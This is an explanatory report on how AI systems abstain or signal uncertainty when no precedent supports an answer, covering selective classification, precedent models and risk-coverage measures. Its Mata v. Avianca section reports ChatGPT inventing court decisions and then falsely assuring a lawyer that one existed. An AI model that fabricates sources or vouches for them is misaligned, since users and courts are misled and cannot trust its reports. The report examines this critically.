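# Abstention and uncertainty signals in AI systems that lack a supporting precedent, and their effect on user reliance

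## What is abstention, and what counts as having no precedent?

An AI system abstains when it gives no definite answer because the answer would be too likely to be wrong or unsupported. For example, a medical classifier might label a tumour neither "benign" nor "malignant", and a chatbot might write that it does not know. Research on abstention goes back to at least 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). Abstention matters more now that millions of people use language models, which can produce fluent answers with reasons attached even when nothing supports them.

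### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air carriage. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the time limit. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, reconstructed what followed, partly from the chat history.

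Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue the point. The reply described the treaty and bankruptcy law in broad terms, noted that the answer depended on the law of the country hosting the lawsuit, and then asserted that a bankruptcy filing does toll the limit, but it cited no case. Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT generated them. The lawyers later acknowledged that six of the decisions did not exist. One, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", has a docket number and a citation that belong to two other cases. It starts with a wrongful-death claim and continues with a different plaintiff whom an airline had refused to board. Another, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as precedent. When Schwartz eventually asked whether Varghese was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was in the commercial legal databases.

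Castel ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 because the lawyers had acted in bad faith. They stood by the decisions after both the airline and the court had failed to find them. Schwartz had also looked for the full text of Varghese, found nothing and kept quiet about it. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

Courts now see such filings regularly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Most of these parties represent themselves, but more than 800 cases involve licensed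 lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

The trend probably reversed during 2026. In February the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) said the problem "is getting worse—not better". Since then, Robert's quarterly counts have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reported declines in the second and third quarters. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doubts there are many cases, all things considered. I would not rely heavily on the size of the fall, though.

 

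Excluding this year's quarters, the database contains 944 cases, about 230 more than it did in late December 2025. This suggests decisions are still being added months after their date, so the counts for the latest quarters may still grow. The database also misses any fabrication that no judge noticed.

When Schwartz typed "show me more cases", ChatGPT gave him a speculative justification, meaning reasons for an answer that no source or past case available to the system supports. The answer may still turn out to be right. ChatGPT could instead have kept its answer and attached an uncertainty signal, meaning words, numbers or marks that show the user an answer may be wrong. For example, it could have called the tolling argument plausible and added that it could cite no decision adopting it. Or it could have abstained, giving neither a verdict on tolling nor any cases.

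An uncertainty signal has to identify the relevant gap in the system's support. ChatGPT's first reply included a hedge about differences between countries. That hedge was questionable because, as Castel pointed out, courts have generally held that the Convention aims at uniform limitation periods. The reply didn't mention the uncertainty that mattered, which was the absence of cases.

Researchers differ on whether a hedged answer counts as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. For studying users, a narrower definition that covers only withheld answers works better, because a person can still adopt a hedged answer.

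### What makes a precedent qualified

In this report, a "qualified precedent" is a past case, training example or source that is relevant, reliable and authoritative enough to support the present answer. The term is not standard in law or machine learning. A precedent is relevant if it bears on the question, reliable if it is genuine and accurate, and authoritative if it comes from a source entitled to settle the question and is still in force.

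Among court cases, Varghese fails on reliability because no court ever issued it. *In re Rimstat*, which the text of Varghese cites under its correct name and citation, is a real appeals decision, but it fails on relevance because it deals with sanctions for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay. Castel found the same problem in the brief, where only one of the real authorities supported the proposition for which the lawyers had cited it, and another did so in part. A case fails on authority when a higher court has overturned it. Hicks describes a recent test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

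Some of these failures take more work to catch than others. A free lookup tool can show whether a citation exists, and a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision, can show whether the decision still stands. To check relevance, Hicks recommends reading the case carefully.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) uses tumour data to explain the field to philosophers. Each training example pairs measurements of a tumour, such as its smallest nucleus perimeter and its proportion of concave points, with the label "benign" or "malignant". An old tumour is relevant to a new one if the two are alike in the features that bear on malignancy. The example is reliable if nobody mismeasured the nucleus or mistyped the label. Its authority depends on where the label came from. A laboratory examination of the tissue, which can settle the diagnosis, has more authority than a trainee's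 guess from a scan.

Other systems search a collection of documents before they answer. Suppose a nurse asks such a system for the maximum dose of a drug for a child. A leaflet on adult doses is irrelevant, even though it shares most of the question's words. A scanned page with a misread decimal point is on topic but unreliable. An accurate copy of a guideline lacks authority if the publisher has withdrawn the guideline.

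All of this is a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't specify how much is enough. Formal models of precedent use a stricter definition, under which a case is undecided when no past case forces its outcome.

### Safety refusals and deferral

A chatbot may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to missing support. Wen and colleagues' framework includes three grounds for declining. The question may be unanswerable, because it is ambiguous or because nobody could know the answer; the model may lack confidence in its answer; or the question or answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. In the formal version, each ground gets a score between 0 and 1, and the system refuses outright if any score is 0.

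That suits an engineer who needs one final decision, but it is less helpful for asking whether a system can detect its limits. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well be able to give a correct, well-sourced answer, and more sources would not change the refusal. When a system abstains for lack of knowledge, however, better evidence or a clearer question can remove the reason for abstaining. The two are often worded the same way, for example as "I can't help with that", so a researcher who counts refusals by keyword can easily add them together.

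Deferral is abstention that hands the decision to a person or another system, whereas a bare "I don't know" leaves the user to find help alone. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a model that handles the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to a human expert, which saves time if few cases go to the expert. Deferral helps only if the recipient can do better than the model. In Mata, the brief passed from Schwartz to his colleague Peter LoDuca, who checked its style but read none of the cases before signing it.

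### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues model abstention by adding a rejector to a predictor h. The rejector decides whether to let each prediction through. For an input x, the combined model returns h(x) if the rejector accepts and ∅, meaning no prediction, if it does not.

In ambiguity rejection, a system abstains because similar known cases have different answers. For example, a new tumour may have measurements close to those of many known tumours, some benign and some malignant. More examples of the same kind will not help if the measurements cannot separate the two classes. Hendrickx and colleagues also include cases where the model is too simple for the pattern, such as a model with a straight boundary where the true one curves.

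Novelty rejection means abstaining because few or no known cases resemble the input. If a broken sensor reports a nucleus many times larger than any in the training data, the classifier will still assign the tumour to a class, even though it was trained on nothing similar. Schwartz's question was closer to this kind of case. Avianca's lawyers pointed out that he had cited no existing authority for tolling, and the court mentioned no conflicting decisions in its order.

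The difference affects how engineers build the rejector. A novelty rejector can filter inputs before they reach the predictor, since it only has to compare them with the training data. An ambiguity rejector generally needs information from the predictor, such as its confidence, so any faults in that confidence also affect the rejector's decisions.

### Measuring answers and reliance

Selective prediction is the general term for letting a system answer some inputs and withhold an answer on the rest. Suppose such a system receives 100 questions. It answers 80 and gets 72 of them right. It withholds an answer on the other 20, of which it would have answered 14 correctly. A user then accepts or rejects each of the 80 answers.

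| Term | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of inputs that the system answers | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Selective risk | Error rate on the inputs that it answers | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Over-abstention | Withholding an answer that the system could have given correctly | 14 of the 20 withheld answers |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right | The system states 90% confidence in every answer, and 72 of 80 (90%) are right |
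| Overreliance | Accepting wrong output | The user accepts 6 of the 8 wrong answers, or 75% |
| Underreliance | Rejecting correct output | The user rejects 9 of the 72 right answers, or 12.5% |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right output and rejecting wrong output | 63 accepted and 2 rejected correctly: 65 of 80, or 81% |

With full coverage, the system would have made 14 errors. Abstention prevents 6 of them but also withholds 14 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is, which also determines the confidence threshold. Selective risk means little without coverage, because a system that answers one easy question out of 100 and gets it right has a selective risk of zero.

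Good calibration can also make a system look more useful than it is. The system in the example is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same 90% confidence, which doesn't help the user find the eight wrong ones. A user who accepted all 80 answers without checking them would reach 90% appropriate reliance, compared with 81% for the more selective user, even though overreliance would be at its maximum. An experimenter who reported only the combined figure for appropriate reliance would miss this overreliance.

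### Reasons and the limits of knowledge

In 2020 Phillips and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed four principles of explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for all its outputs. Its explanations should be understandable to the people who receive them, and should correctly reflect how it produced the output. The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended or when it has sufficient confidence in its output. Schuster sees abstention as a direct way to put this principle into practice, because it makes those limits explicit to users.

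Requiring reasons can discourage abstention. A developer who checks only that every output comes with an explanation will reward a system for producing one even when nothing supports the answer. ChatGPT would have passed that check in Mata, where it supplied more holdings each time it was asked for them. Such explanations violate the principle of accurate explanation, but a user can rarely detect this by reading them. Schwartz told the court that the fake cases had captions, judges' names and legal analysis that sounded authentic.

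The conflict eases if an abstention is treated as an output that needs its own reasons. The system would then have to report that the nearest known cases disagree, that none is near, or that a search found no decision on tolling. A doctor can order another measurement if told that the nearest tumours disagree, or check the sensor if told that the reading is unlike any on record. How well a system can give such reasons depends partly on how it is built. Schuster distinguishes "attached" from "merged" abstention by how designers integrate the option into the algorithm, and argues that one type is better equipped to explain why it abstained.

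## When does a past case support a new decision, and when does none?

Research on artificial intelligence and law has produced a strict test for whether a past case supports a new decision. The philosopher John Horty proposed it in 2011 as part of his work on formal models of how precedents constrain later decisions. His "result model" relies on a fortiori reasoning, which means that if the grounds for an outcome were strong enough in one case, stronger grounds must be enough in another. If a landlord owed compensation for leaving a tenant without heating for ten days, a landlord who did so for twenty days owes it too, provided that nothing else in the second case favours the landlord more.

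### Horty's result model

To use the model, someone first has to describe every case by the same list of dimensions. A dimension is a feature known to favour one outcome as its value moves one way and the opposite outcome as it moves the other way. For example, the number of days without heating is a dimension because more days always favour the tenant.

A past case with outcome o forces o on a new case if the new case is at least as favourable to o on every dimension. With c′ for the past case and c for the new one, the condition is

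v(d, c) ≥ₒ v(d, c′) for every dimension d,

where v(d, c) is the value of dimension d in case c, and ≥ₒ means "at least as favourable to outcome o". If no past case meets the condition for either outcome, the new case is undecided.

The model assigns no weights to dimensions, so a precedent does not bind a new case that is much stronger on nine dimensions but slightly weaker on the tenth. This leaves many cases undecided, but the system can give a checkable reason for every forced decision. It can name the past case and show that every difference between the two either favours the same outcome or does not affect it.

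### Three web shops

*Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) illustrates the model with three web shops that somebody has already judged. A trustmark means the shop is registered with a company that vouches for it. A fake payment option means the shop displays a safe way to pay that doesn't work.

| Past case | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Outcome |
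| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Trustworthy |
| Shop 2 | No | No | Yes | 5 | Untrustworthy |
| Shop 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Untrustworthy |

A new shop that matches Shop 1 except that it has only 3 complaints must count as trustworthy, because that difference is in its favour.

Suppose a new shop has no trustmark, a terms page, no fake payment option and 4 complaints. Shop 1 does not support calling it trustworthy, because Shop 1 had a trustmark, which the new shop lacks. Shop 2 does not support calling it untrustworthy, because the new shop is better on three dimensions. Shop 3 comes closest to supporting a decision. Neither shop has a trustmark, both have a terms page, and the new shop has more complaints. But Shop 3 had a fake payment option and the new shop doesn't, so the new shop is undecided.

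The only trustworthy precedent had a trustmark, and both untrustworthy ones had a fake payment option. A shop with neither feature is therefore undecided, whether it has no complaints or a thousand. A person might find a thousand complaints decisive, but no past case in the file establishes that.

A past case can decide a new one even when the new one is unfamiliar. Suppose a shop has no trustmark, a fake payment option and 10,000 complaints. No past case closely resembles it, so a detector that measures distance from known cases might well flag it. Shop 3 still forces the outcome "untrustworthy", because every difference between the two makes the new shop worse.

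Adding past cases to the file does not always settle more new ones, either. Shop 2 is at least as bad as Shop 3 on every dimension, so Shop 3 already forces every outcome that Shop 2 could, and deleting Shop 2 would not change any of them.

### When some facts are missing

So far the example has assumed that somebody knows all four facts. In practice a program can look up complaints and trustmarks, may overlook a terms page, and cannot detect a fake payment option at all, because someone has to start paying to find out. Odekerken and colleagues therefore let each dimension have a set of possible values. A "completion" is what results from picking one possible value for every dimension. They then define three notions:

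- The justification status of a fully described case is the outcome that the past cases force, or "undecided" if they force none.
- An incompletely described case is stable if all its completions have the same justification status, and unstable otherwise.
- Ruling out a possible value is relevant to a given status if doing so is part of some minimal way of making the case stable with that status. "Minimal" means ruling out no more than necessary.

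Suppose nobody has yet checked the payment option of the shop with 4 complaints. If the option is fake, Shop 3 forces the outcome "untrustworthy". If it is genuine or absent, the outcome is undecided. The case is therefore unstable, and the payment option is the fact to investigate.

Relevance is more useful when several facts are missing. For example, suppose a shop has no trustmark and 6 complaints, and an analyst doesn't know whether it has a terms page or whether its payment option is fake. If the payment option is fake, the shop is untrustworthy, and if not, its status is undecided. A terms page changes neither result, so the analyst can skip it and check the payment option.

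A case can also be stable and undecided. If the test finds no fake payment option, the shop with 4 complaints is undecided and there is nothing left to check on the four dimensions, so somebody has to decide without a precedent. A system that reports only "undecided" doesn't show its user whether to gather more facts or exercise judgement.

The computation needed to check stability by testing every completion grows quickly. Six dimensions with six possible values each give 46,656 completions. Odekerken and colleagues prove that the program only has to check the extreme completions, which are those most favourable to each side. There are only two of these if the possible values of every dimension run from a single worst to a single best, but the number can grow exponentially if some values cannot be ranked against each other.

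### The Dutch police system

The web shop example comes from police work. The Dutch police receive thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, many of them about shops that didn't deliver, and analysts check suspicious shops by hand. In 2020, Odekerken and Bex described a system for this work in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, while they were still building it. By 2023, a national police force had a simplified version of the precedent model in its decision-support system.

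In the 2020 design, a program downloads the shop's pages, extracts features and queries outside organisations. Hand-written rules turn the results into factors for or against the shop. For example, if a shop displays a trustmark logo but the trustmark company has not registered the shop, the logo counts as fake. The program then compares the factors with earlier cases and advises "bona fide", "mala fide" or "undecided". Because the police take mala fide shops offline and can put bona fide ones on a white list, an analyst reviews every piece of advice.

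Odekerken and Bex worried that analysts would come to trust the system's advice too readily, so they proposed listing facts that could still overturn it. Their sample message says that a shop seems bona fide because its Chamber of Commerce and VAT numbers check out, but that a foreign bank account would change the advice. It adds that the analyst can look for one by making a payment. This is a much more specific uncertainty signal than a general warning that the system may be wrong. They report no test of whether it makes analysts check more often or decide better.

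When the precedents support neither outcome for a shop, the model allows the analyst to choose either one and add the case to the file. That choice can settle many later cases. If the analyst calls the shop with 4 complaints untrustworthy, every later shop with no trustmark and at least 4 complaints is also untrustworthy, even if it has a terms page and a working payment option. If the analyst calls it trustworthy, every later shop with a terms page, no fake payment option and at most 4 complaints is also trustworthy, with or without a trustmark.

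The system relies on the file being consistent, which means that no past case forces an outcome on another case that received the opposite one. Adding a decision on an undecided case cannot make the file inconsistent, but adding one that contradicts a forced outcome would. An analyst who disagrees with a forced outcome therefore has to leave the decision out, remove or correct the older cases that conflict with it, or correct the description of the new case.

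The analyst may also decide before knowing every fact. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) allows a past case to have open values too. An analyst who thinks a working safe payment option settles the matter can record the shop as trustworthy whatever its complaints turn out to be. The decision then applies to every possible value, which makes it a broader precedent than any single fully described shop.

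### Fitness to drive

Three simple cases show how the model works but not how often it gives an answer. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken tried it on records from the Dutch office that decides whether licence applicants are medically fit to drive (*An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*). The office decides many applications by clear rules and leaves the rest to medical experts. It was reluctant to use machine learning because it lacks transparency, and wanted to know whether reasoning from past cases could support the experts.

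After removing obvious errors, the researchers had 30,584 cases. They derived the direction of each dimension from its correlation with the outcome, and an expert at the office corrected the results. They compared the precedent rule with a simpler method, nearest-case similarity, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case and ignores these directions. A combined model used the precedent rule when that rule forced a single outcome and similarity otherwise.

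Past cases forced a single outcome in 2,926 of the 7,630 test cases and did not in the other 4,704. The researchers did not test a system that abstains on unforced cases, but the figures below, calculated from their tables, show how one would have done. The similarity figures in the first two rows also assume that similarity gives the same answers alone as it does inside the combined model.

| Test cases | Number | Precedent rule correct | Nearest-case similarity correct |
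| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single outcome forced | 2,926 | 2,742 (93.7%) | 2,785 (95.2%) |
| No single outcome forced | 4,704 | Abstains | 4,219 (89.7%) |
| All | 7,630 | – | 7,004 (91.8%) |

Abstaining on unforced cases would thus give about 93.7% accuracy at 38% coverage, compared with 91.8% for similarity at full coverage. Accuracy would rise by about two percentage points, but more than 60% of the answers would be withheld. Similarity would have given the correct answer in 4,219 of the withheld cases, so most of the abstention would be over-abstention.

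The precedent rule also seems to do slightly worse than similarity on the cases it decides. This fits the overall results. Similarity alone was more accurate (91.8%) than the combined model (91.2%), although the paper's abstract calls the combined model the most accurate. An engineer who wanted to use "forced" and "unforced" to decide when to answer would do better to take the answer itself from similarity.

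The errors occur mainly because past cases contradict one another. Of the 15,843 cases without free text, only 54.5% were consistent. For each of the rest, some other case forced the opposite outcome. This can happen when experts judge similar applicants differently, when an expert makes a mistake, or when the file records the direction of a dimension incorrectly. Nouwens and colleagues found examples of the last problem.

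A few unusual decisions can make a large file inconsistent, so the 54.5% doesn't mean that nearly half of the decisions were mistakes. If an expert once declared a seriously ill applicant fit, that case requires "fit" for everyone who is healthier on every dimension, and so conflicts with every rejection among them. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) report in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* that, in earlier experiments on three other datasets, removing between 0.32% and 11.35% of the cases was enough to restore consistency. They would rather keep every case and score each one by how far the rest of the file supports citing it. A well-supported case then means that similar cases "usually" get the same outcome, rather than "always".

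Free text is the other problem, and it mostly affects coverage. Medical experts use text fields for observations that fit no other format, and these notes have no natural order from less to more favourable. The precedent rule therefore could not handle 2,657 of the 4,704 unforced cases. These cases are undecided because the model cannot process their text, even though a suitable precedent may well exist.

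These cases are also the main reason unforced cases were harder than forced ones. The combined model, which falls back on similarity here, got 86.3% of them right. By subtraction, it got about 94% of the other 2,047 unforced cases right, close to the 95.2% for similarity on forced cases. Withholding only the free-text cases and using similarity for the rest would have given roughly 94.7% accuracy at 65% coverage, which beats the precedent rule on both measures. This was calculated after the fact on one test set, so it may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that "undecided" was a poor predictor of which answers would be wrong in these records.

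"Correct" here means agreeing with the medical expert. Where the experts contradict each other, no system could agree with all of them, and the expert may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as errors. Staff at the office particularly valued alerts about such inconsistencies. Nouwens and colleagues conclude that full automation is infeasible and that a tool for experts might work but needs testing in real decision-making.

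### What disqualifies a precedent

A qualified precedent must be relevant, reliable and authoritative. Horty's model tests only for relevance and assumes that every past decision meets the other two requirements, which courts cannot assume.

In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) add courts and dates to the model to check whether a classifier that predicts legal outcomes respects precedent. A case can bind a new one only if it is relevant, was decided earlier, and comes from a court with authority over the court now deciding. Even then, it loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so by deciding a later relevant case differently. It also lacks force if it was decided "per incuriam", meaning that the court went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so.

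Their main example has six relevant past cases and a new one before the High Court of England and Wales. The plaintiff won four of the six, so a system that counted similar cases would find for the plaintiff. But two of the cases, one for each side, come from County Courts, whose decisions are not binding. The Supreme Court decided a third for the plaintiff but overruled it in a later case, which the defendant won. A fourth, also for the plaintiff, went against that later decision without authority. This leaves one case for the plaintiff and the later Supreme Court decision. The higher court's decision prevails, so the defendant must win.

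Working out which cases still count can require tracing a long chain of decisions. If the decision that overruled a precedent was itself per incuriam, the precedent regains its force. If two equally recent decisions from courts of equal rank conflict, the model returns both outcomes, and a system using it would have good grounds to abstain. Di Florio and colleagues present a logical framework and leave applications to future work. Applying it would require a record of the court, date and relevance of every past case, and most machine-learning datasets contain nothing comparable.

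A valid precedent may also fail to apply because the new case differs in some important way. Lawyers call this "distinguishing" the precedent. Horty's model uses a mechanical rule, under which a precedent can be distinguished if the new case is weaker on any dimension. The rule only works if someone has listed the dimensions in advance, which is difficult for something like a rude comment on a forum.

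Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, use judgement instead of the fixed dimensions to decide which past cases apply. They retrieve the cases whose text is most similar to the new one (15 in the main experiments), and a person or a language model labels each "Precedent" or "Doesn't Apply". The outcomes of the cases labelled "Precedent" determine the decision.

The method was tested on two tasks: keeping or removing comments in three Reddit communities, and rating how toxic posts are from the viewpoint of two groups of people. In four of the five groups, it brought decisions closer to those the group had made than written rules or guidelines did. The gains were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points with human labellers and 20.8 to 32.9 points with a language model. In the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, the difference was not statistically significant. The human study was fairly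 small, with 35 Reddit users and 60 people from a survey platform.

The benefit apparently depended on the precedents being binding, so that people's own labels determined the outcome. The human participants also gave a final decision that did not have to follow the cases they had just labelled as precedents. In the four groups that had improved, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from written rules. In AmItheAsshole, by contrast, only the free decisions were significantly more accurate.

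The labelling step could also trigger abstention. If none of the 15 retrieved cases applies, the system has found similar text but no precedent, and it could report this. The guarantee would be weaker than Horty's, because if the retrieved cases include both outcomes, a labeller who already favours one can reach it by marking the cases with the other outcome "Doesn't Apply". The method doesn't require a reason for each label, although someone else can inspect the choice through the list of chosen precedents.

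### Finding precedents after the decision

In all these systems, the past cases produce the decision. Researchers also use precedents to justify a decision that has already been made. An opaque classifier makes a prediction, and a separate program then looks for past cases that support it. The method that Peters and colleagues work on does this through an argument game. A proponent cites a past case with the predicted outcome, an opponent points out differences or cites a counterexample, and the proponent tries to answer. If the proponent has a winning strategy, the user sees it as a graph.

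In a fictional example, a proponent and an opponent argue over whether to label a new incident as terrorism. The incident has 3 casualties and involved simple weapons. The proponent cites a past terrorist attack with 15 casualties and sophisticated weapons. The opponent replies that the new incident is a weaker example because it has fewer casualties. The proponent answers that the simpler weapons make up for this, because in this example sophisticated weapons suggest organised crime.

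The classifier may have used none of this reasoning. The program does not examine the classifier's internal workings, so the user would see the same argument about weapons even if the classifier had relied on the month of the incident or an error in the data. Peters and colleagues call the results "justifications" and state that these do not explain the classifier's actual behaviour, only the assumptions under which its decision can be justified. A user who takes the graph as an account of how the classifier reached its output is mistaken, even if every cited case is real.

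A more serious problem for abstention is that the original game can justify any prediction. The proponent may answer an objection with an empty reply, which in effect adopts the precedent's outcome despite the differences. Such a justification is no evidence that the prediction has support. It can come close to speculative justification, because the past case exists but there may be no reason to apply its outcome to the new one.

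In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (August 2026), Peters, Bex and Prakken removed the empty reply and used the game itself as the classifier. The proponent now has to show that the new case's advantages outweigh its weaknesses, according to the researchers' data-derived rankings of the dimensions. The game can therefore fail to justify either outcome, which the researchers regard as useful information. On data about customers leaving a telephone company, one version of the method justified neither outcome for about 13% of the customers.

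It can also justify both outcomes, as the two versions did for 86% and 97% of the people in COMPAS, a dataset about whether convicted criminals reoffend. For nearly everyone, then, there was a winning argument from precedent that they would reoffend and another that they would not. An official who saw only one could easily find it convincing.

When the game justified exactly one outcome, its answers were often more reliable. In the other version on the telephone data, this happened for only 19% of customers. The method was right about 95% of them, compared with 76% of all customers when it guessed the more common outcome for the rest. Much of this gain came from selecting easier cases, since a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, also improved from 79% on all customers to 94% on the same 19%. In the telephone data, unlike in the fitness-to-drive records, the precedents were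 a good guide to which answers were likely to be right, though they hardly improved the answers themselves.

Peters and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The stricter game would decide a case whenever it justifies a single outcome. A stronger classifier would decide the rest, and the original game would supply justifications for the classifier's predictions. This would keep coverage at 100%, but it would remove the signal that a case has no clear precedent, because the user would get a past case and an argument even when the stricter game supported neither outcome or both. To avoid this, the system would have to show which cases the stricter game could not settle, or abstain on them.

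## At what confidence should a system withhold its prediction?

The precedent models sort new cases into forced and undecided. Most classifiers instead attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to every answer, and someone has to choose the threshold below which the system abstains. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in papers published in 1957 and 1970, for situations where someone can assign numerical penalties to errors and abstentions.

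### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs w, an abstention costs a and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)w on average, while abstaining costs a. The system should therefore answer when

(1 − p)w < a, or equivalently p > 1 − a/w.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of w = 10, abstaining has a loss of a = 2, and a correct answer has no loss. The system should then withhold any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. An answer that is 90% likely to be right has an expected loss of 1, which is lower than the loss from abstaining, while one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected loss of 3. The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to w. With two classes, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining has no benefit once its loss is at least half that of an error.

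In the earlier example of 100 questions, giving the 20 withheld answers would have added 6 errors, for a total penalty of 60, whereas the total penalty for withholding them was 40. If the penalty for each abstention had been more than 3, answering those 20 questions would have been better.

One error is often worse than another, and each answer then needs its own confidence threshold. Suppose the penalty is 100 for calling a malignant tumour benign, 10 for calling a benign one malignant, and still 2 for abstaining. The system should answer "benign" only if its confidence in that answer is above 98%, and "malignant" only if it is above 80%.

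The rule requires p to be a real probability, but a trained network outputs only a score, so the threshold of 0.8 is right only if the scores are calibrated. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, the system gives them at an average loss of 3 each, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 2. If answers with a score of 0.7 are right 90% of the time, the system withholds them at a loss of 2 each, when answering would have meant an average loss of 1.

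Many organisations can't quantify the loss from an abstention but know how many errors or abstentions they can tolerate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini et al., 2024) describes two ways to state the problem without that figure. An engineer can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective risk. A clinic whose specialists can review 200 scans a week would probably set a minimum coverage, since that limits how many scans the system refers to them.

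### Risk-coverage curves

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. They pair a predictor f with a selection function g, which does the rejector's job: g(x) is the probability that the system releases its answer to input x. In most systems g is simply 1 or 0. Coverage and selective risk are then

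coverage = E[g(X)], selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)],

where E is the average over all inputs and ℓ is the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

El-Yaniv and Wiener mainly studied the noise-free case, in which at least one of the rules the learner considers classifies every input correctly. A system can then avoid errors altogether by keeping every rule that fits the training examples and answering only when all of them agree. No other zero-error strategy has higher coverage, and they point out that this one does not work by thresholding a confidence score. However, for rules that draw a straight boundary between two classes, they constructed a distribution of inputs on which any zero-error system has to abstain on everything.

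Horty's precedent model is an example of this strategy, applied to the family of all rules that respect the direction of every dimension. If the file is consistent, a past case forces an outcome exactly when every rule in the family that fits the file gives that outcome. If the file contradicts itself, as the fitness-to-drive records did, no rule in the family fits it.

Real data is noisy, so engineers usually rank predictions from most to least confident and check how risk changes as the system answers more of them. Suppose a system makes ten predictions and the ones ranked 5th, 8th and 10th are wrong.

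| Predictions answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Top 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| Top 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| Top 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Raising the threshold does not always reduce the risk. Going from 70% to 50% coverage withholds two correct answers and keeps the one error, so the risk rises from 14% to 20%. Someone who can accept a 15% risk should choose 70% coverage.

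Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which here is the average of the risks at all ten coverage levels, or 12.8%. A lower area is better, but the area depends on both the predictor's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors. Even a perfect ranking, with the errors in the last three places, would have an area of 6.5%, because the predictor is wrong three times in ten. A more accurate predictor can therefore have a smaller area even if its confidence scores are less informative. Subtracting the area of the perfect ranking leaves an excess of 6.3 points, which is a fairer measure of the ranking.

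The area also averages over coverage levels that perhaps nobody wants to use. A system with errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8 would have a worse area, at 14.6%, but no errors at 50% coverage, where the original system has a 20% risk. Errors higher in the ranking add more to the area, from 1 point at rank 10 to 29 points at rank 1. For a buyer who already knows the coverage they need, the risk at that coverage is more useful than the area.

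### Why calibration does not improve the ranking

Chow's rule requires calibrated confidence scores, but the risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score, for example, changes neither the order nor the curve, although a threshold of 0.8 then accepts fewer predictions. Recalibrating scores can likewise put the threshold in the right place without making the system better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

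In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far a system falls short of the perfect ranking. If the system's accuracy at full coverage is A, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to coverage A and an accuracy of A/c at any higher coverage c. They trace the shortfall to five sources: inputs whose correct label is inherently unpredictable, a model too simple for the task, errors in the ranking, chance variation in a finite sample, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the data.

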